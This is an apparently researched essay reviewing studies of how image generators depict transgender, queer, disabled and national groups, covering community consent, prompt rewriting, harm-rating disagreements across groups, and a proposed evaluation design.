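The researchers borrowed a method from the social sciences that splits measurement into three steps. People first define a vague idea precisely, then turn the definition into a scoring tool, and finally apply the tool to images. As an invented example, the definition for a guide cane might require that the person hold it in a way that would find obstacles. The scoring tool would then include a question about how the cane is held, which a person or a program would answer for each new image.

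When deciding what makes a good picture is a separate step from designing the software, people who know nothing about AI can take part in the decision. Developers usually bring them in only at the end, to rate finished images on questions somebody else has already chosen.

Johnson and colleagues also tried using a multimodal language model, which can interpret images, to apply the communities' scoring guides automatically, and found several limitations. A model trained on few images of Pallanguzhi boards may not recognise an incorrect one, however carefully the community has described it. People therefore still need to check the scores, even with a better definition.

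This study didn't retrain a generator either, and it dealt with objects. Players can list the parts of a drum, and most of them would probably agree on the list, but no such list exists for an appropriate picture of a transgender woman.

### Artists who don't want to be included

This case assumes that communities want generators to depict them better and are willing to supply the material. Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States between March and May 2024 for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, and many rejected that assumption. Eight had never used generative AI and six rarely used it, whereas the artists in the team's earlier workshops had spent five weeks with it.

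Their most direct objection was that companies had taken their work without asking, which they called "stealing" and "theft". One artist now shares art only in person. The artist worried that a generator might already have learned from a forgotten blog from 2013, and didn't trust any company to respect an opt-out. Some fan fiction writers open their stories with a request not to scrape them, though the participant who described this didn't think it would stop anybody.

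Asking artists for permission would help, but it would not satisfy everyone. One artist said it would make the technology feel much more ethical. She still worried that people would use the resulting model to make pictures the artists would hate, including images that demean others. Artists who give permission cannot know everything they are agreeing to, because nobody can list in advance every use of a general-purpose generator.

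Beyond the question of permission, artists objected that a generator cuts a picture off from the person who made it. Many made work as gifts or to build friendships and communities, and several had come to understand their own identity through other people's art. They also worried that companies would use generators to avoid paying illustrators and writers. A perfectly representative model could make that worse, since a client who could generate a convincing queer couple would have one less reason to hire a queer artist.

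Taylor and colleagues conclude that adding more queer art to the training data would not support queer artists. "Erasure is only harmful when one *wants* to be included," they write. They also cite critics who argue that including marginalised people in a harmful technology can hurt them, for example when better recognition of Black faces helps the police watch Black people.

*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) makes a related argument about women, based on an audit of a program that developers use to choose training data by rating how attractive pictures are. The paper warns that filters that bring more women into that data could worsen the problem of nonconsensual sexual images, but acknowledges that nobody outside the companies knows whether the products people abuse relied on this program. On this view, generators already draw women well enough for people to use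 the images against them, and drawing transgender people equally well would expose them to the same abuse.

If the artists and photographers who know a community best withhold their work, image generators will continue to be trained on pornography and outsiders' pictures of that community, which hurts the people depicted. A transgender shop owner who wants a usable advertising picture, for example, would be worse off. The artists could answer that repairing a company's product isn't their job, and that the shop owner could hire one of them. Many small businesses can't afford to, but that doesn't seem to oblige an artist to give the work away.

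The 15 artists can't speak for queer artists in general, let alone for everyone a generator depicts. Taylor and colleagues sought both positive and negative attitudes in their recruitment notice, but most of those who replied were critical, and only two said they liked generative AI. Only one made a living mainly from art, so the worry about jobs was mostly for other people. Some would accept a different kind of model. One considered a generator trained on a "consensual dataset" more ethical, and several liked the strange pictures that early generators made. Taylor and colleagues think developers could produce such pictures from much smaller datasets.

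### Consent, pay and control

A photograph can need the consent of several people. The artists spoke mainly as makers of pictures, and the survey respondents worried about the people in them. The three disability organisations had to address both concerns. The Kenyan organisation for people with vision impairments asked its members whether the owner of a group photograph could consent for everyone in it. They decided to leave out pictures that included strangers and to ask the people they knew. The project lead went through schools for photographs of pupils and obtained approval from guardians. The American lead avoided the need for guardians' approval by asking adults to donate pictures of themselves as children.

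These solutions affect who appears in the training data. Excluding strangers removes most street scenes, and most donated images were portraits of one person. A carefully collected dataset may therefore teach a model that disabled people are usually alone, a stereotype disabled people have complained about in generated images.

Consent also requires people to understand what they are agreeing to. Members asked the leads whether bullies could use the pictures and whether their faces would be recognisable in the output. The researchers supplied presentations, webinars and a growing list of answers. Donors to the American collection also asked how the captions would describe them and who would decide the wording, and the lead could tell them that she would. The two organisations for people with dwarfism chose different terms, "people of short stature" in Kenya and "people with dwarfism" in the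 United States, so a company that imposed one term worldwide would have overruled one of them.

Microsoft paid the organisations for their time under contracts, whereas Ungless and colleagues did not pay their survey respondents. Paying for time is simpler than paying for pictures, because a developer can't easily measure how much one photograph contributed to a model. But it doesn't address the artists' concern about lost work. Addressing that would require sharing revenue or limiting commercial use. Taylor and colleagues suggest licences that would require any model built on the data to remain free, partly because companies would find such models less attractive.

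Some of the work is unpleasant as well as time-consuming. Participants in *Queering the Audits* noted that queer workers who label hateful content for a living face a stream of abuse aimed at people like them, often for low pay. A developer who asks transgender people to sort pornographic caricatures from acceptable pictures would be asking them to do the same kind of work.

Control is the hardest to provide after training. Deleting a photograph from a collection does not change a model already trained on it, so a right to withdraw means little unless the developer retrains the model without it. A community organisation could hold the collection and license it for particular uses, an arrangement known as data stewardship. It could then refuse requests from developers of recognition software.

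Thieme and colleagues' contracts asked the organisations to release their collections openly so that more developers would use them. Open release gives up most of the organisations' control over the collections. The American lead's labels recorded each person's age, gender, race or culture, and type of dwarfism. Because dwarfism is usually visible, such labels may reveal little that a stranger couldn't see. A similar collection of transgender people could reveal that someone is transgender when their photograph alone would not, and nobody could recall the copies. For that group, keeping the collection with a trusted organisation looks much safer, even if fewer generators improve as a result.

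None of these studies retrained a generator on pictures a community had chosen and then asked that community to judge the results. A fair test would fine-tune one copy of a model on such a collection and another on the same number of ordinary web pictures, then show members the output of both without telling them which was which. It would also need prompts designed to provoke abusive images, and some judges who had no part in building the collection, since those who spent three months on it might recognise and prefer their own choices.

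## Where the people depicted disagree with other users and with one another

Suppose a designer at a travel company asks an image generator for "a photo of a Bangladeshi person" to put in a brochure, and wants a picture that readers will recognise at a glance. A picture of someone in a village market might please the designer, but it could annoy a Bangladeshi woman who works in a bank in Dhaka and is tired of seeing her country shown that way. It could also mislead a reader who has never met anyone from Bangladesh and takes it as evidence of what people there are like. A developer considering rewriting such prompts therefore has to decide whose wishes count.

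### Three claims on one picture

One reason to follow the designer's wishes is that the designer knows what the picture is for and has to start again if it comes out wrong. Another is that doing so keeps the developer from overruling people about their own work. The main objection is that most of the harm falls on somebody else, and the designer may not know enough about Bangladesh to recognize it.

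The 2023 survey is based on the argument that the people depicted have to live with the insult and its consequences, and are the most likely to notice that something is wrong. But a large group has no single view, and even the survey's 35 respondents disagreed about the offensiveness warning. Someone has to speak for the group, and developers will tend to hear from the members who are easiest to reach.

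Later viewers matter because much of the harm that respondents feared would come through them, and they can far outnumber everyone else. Asking viewers what they like would not reveal this harm, since a viewer can enjoy a picture that leaves them with a false belief. A developer acting for viewers would have to choose pictures by how they affect viewers' beliefs. That would give the company influence over what the public thinks about other people, which many would object to even if they shared the company's aims.

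One way to combine these claims is to give more weight to harms that fall on historically marginalised groups, as Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) propose in *I don’t see myself represented here at all*. In an invented example, a fix lowers satisfaction by one point for 95 of every 100 users and raises it by three points for the other five, who belong to the depicted group. The fix is worth having only if the five users' points count for more than about 6.3 times as much as everyone else's (95 ÷ 15). If the 95 each lose only a tenth of a point, the fix is worth having without any extra weight. The choice of weight may therefore matter less than how much satisfaction other users lose.

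### Fewer stereotypes, but no clear preference

In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve and colleagues tested the kind of rewriting the developer in the example is considering. They started with 100 short prompts naming a nationality, an occupation or an adjective, such as "a photo of a Bangladeshi person". DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core each made four pictures per prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o then answered nine to twelve yes-or-no questions about the pictures, such as whether the clothing reinforced a negative stereotype. The Social Stereotype Index is the share of "yes" answers, from 0 to 1.

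GPT-4o also rewrote the prompts to reduce stereotypes. The Bangladeshi person became confident and smartly dressed, in a city.

| Prompt names | Index before | Index after | Reduction | What happened to the pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nationality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 61% | Bangladeshi people moved from markets and villages to cities, social events and offices |
| An occupation | 0.35 | 0.11 | 69% | "A CEO" became a mixed group around a table, but "a musician" was still a Black man with a guitar |
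| An adjective | 0.37 | 0.18 | 51% | "Beautiful" covered more ethnicities, but "furious" still produced only men |

The same model wrote the new prompts and scored the results, so its scores may have favored pictures that contained what its prompts described. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its answers and found about 88% of them correct, so the reduction is probably at least partly real. But rewriting the prompts also changed things that had little to do with stereotypes. Many of the new pictures showed several people when the prompt had called for one, and those of "a felon" no longer seemed related to the subject.

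The researchers then interviewed 17 people in the United States. Each compared the original and rewritten pictures for nine prompts, which made 153 comparisons. Participants preferred the rewritten set in 72, the original in 66, and neither in 15.

The split of 72 to 66 is close to even. If people had tossed a coin in the 138 comparisons where they chose a side, a result at least this uneven would occur about two times in three. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person made nine choices and may have applied the same taste to all of them. Strong opinions can also produce an even total. If everyone preferred the new pictures of "a beautiful person" and the old pictures of "a Bangladeshi person", those preferences would cancel out.

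Participants often asked for diversity and then chose the familiar stereotype. One woman, P2 in the paper, expected a Bangladeshi person to have dark skin and facial hair, and was inclined to accept pictures that matched. She was also disappointed to see no men among the pictures of "a beautiful person". These reactions are compatible, because she wanted to recognise the identity named in the first prompt and to see a range of genders when the second prompt didn't specify one.

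One woman's idea of a Bangladeshi person came from Indian friends, and she felt more confident describing someone Japanese. People who know little about a group may rely on stereotypes because they have nothing else to judge the picture against. Mack and colleagues found something similar among users who wanted people to "look" disabled. Participants in Richter and colleagues' study mostly wanted proportions close to those they believed were real.

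Preferences could also change when people saw an alternative. Another participant, P17, had expected pictures of "a beautiful person" to look like the conventional set, but he preferred the rewritten set once he saw it. Someone using an ordinary generator would see only one set and might not know to want the other.

Some votes for the original pictures had nothing to do with stereotypes. Participants often picked the set they found more relatable or attractive, even when it matched the prompt less well. Counting all 66 choices as support for stereotypes therefore overstates that support. Similarly, some of the 72 choices may have been made because the office looked nicer.

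### Outsiders and insiders

Barve and colleagues chose participants for variety rather than to judge their own groups, so when a prompt named a nationality, most were probably judging images of people from other countries. Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) compared insiders with outsiders directly in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models*. People in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia gave over 65,000 judgements of photographs and generated images of six ordinary things, including cars, cooking pots and shopfronts. For each image, one person from each region marked the regions where similar objects could be found.

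The generators' pictures of Africa and Southeast Asia were exaggerated, often showing rudimentary infrastructure and cheap tools that the real photographs did not. Thieme and colleagues summarise the study as finding that outsiders tended to favour exaggerated, stereotypical images of a region and to overlook realistic ones. The study had only 15 to 25 judges per region, and its pictures were of objects such as cooking pots, not of people who could be insulted by them. Still, if people judge pictures of other people in the same way, testing a generator mainly on outsiders would favour caricature.

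Hall and colleagues recommend asking both insiders and outsiders, without reducing their answers to a majority vote. For the brochure, a majority vote could hide the disagreement the developer needs to know about.

### People judging pictures of their own nationality and gender

Ghosh and colleagues first showed 133 people from several continents 50 pictures that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had made of "a person". Each participant picked 20 and arranged them in eight rows, from most to least like what they had expected.

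No picture was widely favoured. Only 19 of the 133 participants put even the most popular one in the top two rows. They agreed more about rejecting one picture, which 55 of them put in the bottom two rows. By the researchers' measure of similarity, that picture was among the most typical of the model's output. A developer might therefore find it easier to get agreement on what to avoid than on what to show.

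The researchers also interviewed 14 users of Stable Diffusion, each of whom looked at pictures for two prompts about their own nationality or gender. A Pakistani woman and a Bangladeshi woman noticed that the generator showed people like them as villagers, and the Bangladeshi woman called this stereotypical. An Indian man from a city saw the same pattern but thought it "makes sense", since most Indians live in the countryside. He had still hoped for one or two city people among the 50 pictures, but there were none.

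Those reactions would lead to different fixes. Barve and colleagues tested rewriting that moved the people in the images to cities and offices, which might please someone tired of village scenes. But a generator that did this every time would leave out the rural majority, and the Indian man had asked for a much smaller change.

The Bangladeshi woman also had a complaint that neither version would resolve. She found the pictures of "a woman from Bangladesh" fairly accurate, but she belongs to an Indigenous community there, and none of the 50 women looked like her. "We're small but we're there," she said. Even a generator that matched the country's population could easily leave a small community out of 50 pictures, so you can't tell from one set whether the model can draw women from hers.

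People can also overlook when images leave out neighbouring groups. Ghosh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants noticed that pictures of South Asians looked Indian, while the Indian participants didn't raise it. A developer who consulted a mostly Indian group of South Asians could miss the problem.

The three non-binary interviewees agreed more with one another. One described the figures as "women-lite", and another saw feminine faces with masculine features added. Flux instead tended to draw masculine-looking figures, so a correction designed for one model could make the other's images worse.

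Filters produced the sharpest reactions. Stable Diffusion's filter had replaced 8 of the 50 pictures of "a woman from Venezuela" with black squares. The Venezuelan interviewee was "too mad to talk" for several minutes after learning why. Although the filter hid those pictures, she still learned how the model depicted women from her country. She was angry mainly at the model, since she also objected to the sexualised pictures that the filter had let through. A Mexican woman said her set of pictures was still bad "even after the censoring".

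These women had reason to want a stricter filter, or a model that didn't need one. Many of the queer artists in the 2025 workshops objected to strict moderation because it treated their lives as obscene. Both groups are marginalised, and Ghosh and colleagues say they don't want developers to rank such groups against one another, so their weighting can't be used to choose between the two. A filter that users can adjust would help people with the pictures they make themselves, but not with the pictures that other people make of them.

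The researchers interviewed one or two people per nationality, so they rightly avoided treating anyone as a spokesperson for a country or gender. The interviews are good evidence that these disagreements exist, but they can't show how common each view is.

### Whether a disability should be visible

Disabled people have judged pictures of disability in two studies that gave them different amounts of control. The earlier study, *They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, Qadri and colleagues, 2024), included 25 people in eight focus groups. The experiment on teaching and AI feedback later condensed its 17 stereotypes into four groups. Participants broadly agreed on the problems, which included figures who looked sad, lonely or incapable, and pictures that made the equipment more prominent than the person.

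They agreed less about what should replace these pictures. One difficulty is whether a picture should show that someone is disabled at all. Thieme and colleagues review research on how disabled people want to appear as avatars, the figures that represent users in virtual worlds. Some consider disability a core part of who they are and want to show it through a cane, a prosthesis, sign language or a symbol. Others play it down, generally or in particular company, to "present a capable self".

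The same person may want their disability shown differently on a dating profile and at a disability pride event, so one default can't suit both. A generator that always shows a wheelchair reduces disability to one sign. But if it never shows any sign of disability, it leaves out people who want theirs to be seen, and viewers may not realise that anyone in the picture is disabled.

The focus groups suggested two changes that would ease this problem. A generator could return several quite different pictures for one prompt, so that a user could choose between a blind woman with a cane and one without. It could also display the prompt with the picture. Viewers would then know that the woman was blind without a recognisable sign, so there would be less pressure to add one.

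Neither offering four pictures nor showing the prompt guarantees a better outcome. The person choosing among the pictures is often nondisabled and may pick the one with a wheelchair every time. A visible prompt discloses the disability to everyone, and some people want a picture of themselves that doesn't disclose it.

In *Toward Community-Led Evaluations of Text-to-Image AI Representations*, Bennett, Kane and Harrington (2025) gave 21 people with disabilities, health conditions or accessibility needs more control by asking them to write and then edit their own prompts on topics they chose. This is a useful special case for studying whose wishes should count, because the person writing the prompt also belonged to the group depicted.

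Participants described being harmed even when they made the pictures themselves, and editing the prompts was largely ineffective. They also identified harms that combined disability with race and class, which a study of disability alone could miss. The researchers sorted the different terms people used into categories for future tests. A test that used only one official vocabulary would represent only some of the people it was about.

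Thieme and colleagues dealt with differences like these by working through advocacy organisations. An organisation has a defined membership and existing ways to debate disagreements, and it can speak for blind people in Kenya without claiming to speak for blind Americans, whose views and equipment may differ. The researchers acknowledge that the balance of power between an organisation and its members varies. Members whom the three organisations didn't reach might also have disagreed with the rest.

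### How harm ratings differ across 30 groups

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DIVE, a dataset built to measure the size of disagreements, which interviews can reveal but not measure. Its 637 raters came in roughly equal numbers from 30 groups, formed by combining two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. They judged 1,000 prompt-image pairs from a public challenge in which people tried to make generators produce unsafe pictures. Of these pairs, 450 involved hate or stereotypes, 300 were sexually explicit and 250 were violent.

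Each rater scored about 50 pairs on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", once for how harmful they found the picture and once for how harmful they thought other people would find it. Overall agreement was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect. Agreement reached 0.8 in the 2023 audit, where annotators recorded what was in a picture, such as nudity or text, rather than judging its harm.

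The next table gives the probability that a rater from the first group scores a picture as more harmful than a rater from the second does. A result of 50% would mean no difference.

| Groups compared | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
| Black and white raters | 57% | 53% |
| Generation Z (18–27) and Generation X (44 and over) | 50.3% | 50.2% |

The differences are statistically significant but small. Knowing that a rater is a Black woman helps a developer predict her rating of a picture a little, but much less than asking her would. Combining characteristics improves the prediction somewhat. Black raters from Generation Z were the most cohesive of the groups defined by age and ethnicity, with about 1.4 times as much agreement among themselves as with everyone else. Overall agreement was only 0.24, however, so raters within that group could still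 disagree considerably.

Small average differences between groups can still change whether a picture is flagged. Companies often ask three to five people about each picture, so Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five. Of the 450 stereotype and hate pairs, panels of South Asian, Latinx or Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that panels drawn from all the other raters would probably have passed.

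Relying on professional judgement would miss more harm. The researchers compared the diverse raters with people trained in safety policy and with two automatic classifiers. The policy raters and both classifiers all passed the same 307 of the 450 stereotype and hate pairs, and each missed many that the diverse raters considered harmful. The rates would differ for ordinary pictures, because the researchers chose pairs on which earlier raters had disagreed. They also didn't know the policy raters' backgrounds, so they couldn't separate the effect of training from that of identity.

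Raters saw more harm to others than to themselves, and the gaps between groups were narrower when they rated harm to others. A developer who asks a panel about harm to the public will therefore find more reported harm and less disagreement between groups than one who asks panelists about harm to themselves.

DIVE doesn't show whether people are stricter about pictures of their own group, because its main comparisons don't match the rater to the person depicted. It recruited only men and women and didn't use disability to define its groups. It also measured reactions to pictures, not fixes, so someone who rated a caricature as completely harmful might still have objected to a system that refused to draw the group depicted.

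### A study that could settle more

None of these studies had both the people depicted and other users try several working fixes on the same tasks. Mack and colleagues came closest, with two working fixes, but their sample was too small to compare disabled with nondisabled people, and participants in the experiment judged pictures that someone else had made. Barve and colleagues let people compare results but not produce them.

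A better study could start with one generator and build several versions of it. One would stay unchanged. Others would drop identity terms and tell the user, refuse the request, point out a specific fault, or let the user edit the person shown. Another would have extra training on pictures that the community had chosen. The study would then run as follows:

1. Recruit and pay people from the depicted group and a similar number of others.
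2. Give everyone the same tasks, such as an advertisement for a shop run by a transgender woman, along with one task of their own choosing, as Bennett and colleagues did.
3. Have each person use several versions in random order, without telling them which is which.
4. Record the number of attempts, the time taken, and whether the person gave up.
5. Ask for a satisfaction rating after each version, and again after explaining what that version does.
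6. Show the pictures to separate panels from the depicted group and the general public, who don't know which version made them.

Asking about satisfaction twice would distinguish dislike of the results from dislike of the method. The 2023 survey could measure only dislike of the method.

The panels should see the discarded pictures as well as the finished ones, because a transgender user who gets a pornographic picture of someone like her has seen it even if she throws it away. For the same reason, the researchers should count people who give up. Otherwise a version that frustrated everyone into stopping early would appear to cause very little harm.

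Panel members from the depicted group would rate how harmful each picture was. For the public, it is more useful to measure beliefs about the group before and after people see a set of pictures. DIVE's raters saw the prompt first and could skip the image, which is a sensible precaution for both panel members and the public.

The panels would need to be large. A standard formula estimates the reliability of an average of k ratings as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the agreement between individual raters. If r is 0.24, as in DIVE, five raters give a reliability of about 0.61, and 13 give about 0.8. Less contentious pictures would need fewer raters. A language model can't simply replace the raters. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small open model to answer as a member of each group, its scores correlated with that group's at only about 0.23. A current model might do better, but researchers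 would still need human ratings to check.

The study would also need many more users than the 2023 survey had. Suppose the depicted group's preference for one fix over another differs from other people's by half a point on a 7-point scale, and individual preferences have a standard deviation of two points. The researchers would need about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They should also publish the spread of answers within each group, because an average near the middle could mean that nobody minds a fix or that half the group hates it.

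A well-funded study could realistically recruit 250 transgender participants, but probably not 250 two-spirit people who want to spend an afternoon with an image generator. Two-spirit people are also among those the generators in the 2023 audit depicted worst. For a community that small, researchers would do better to run longer sessions with a dozen people and report where they disagreed.
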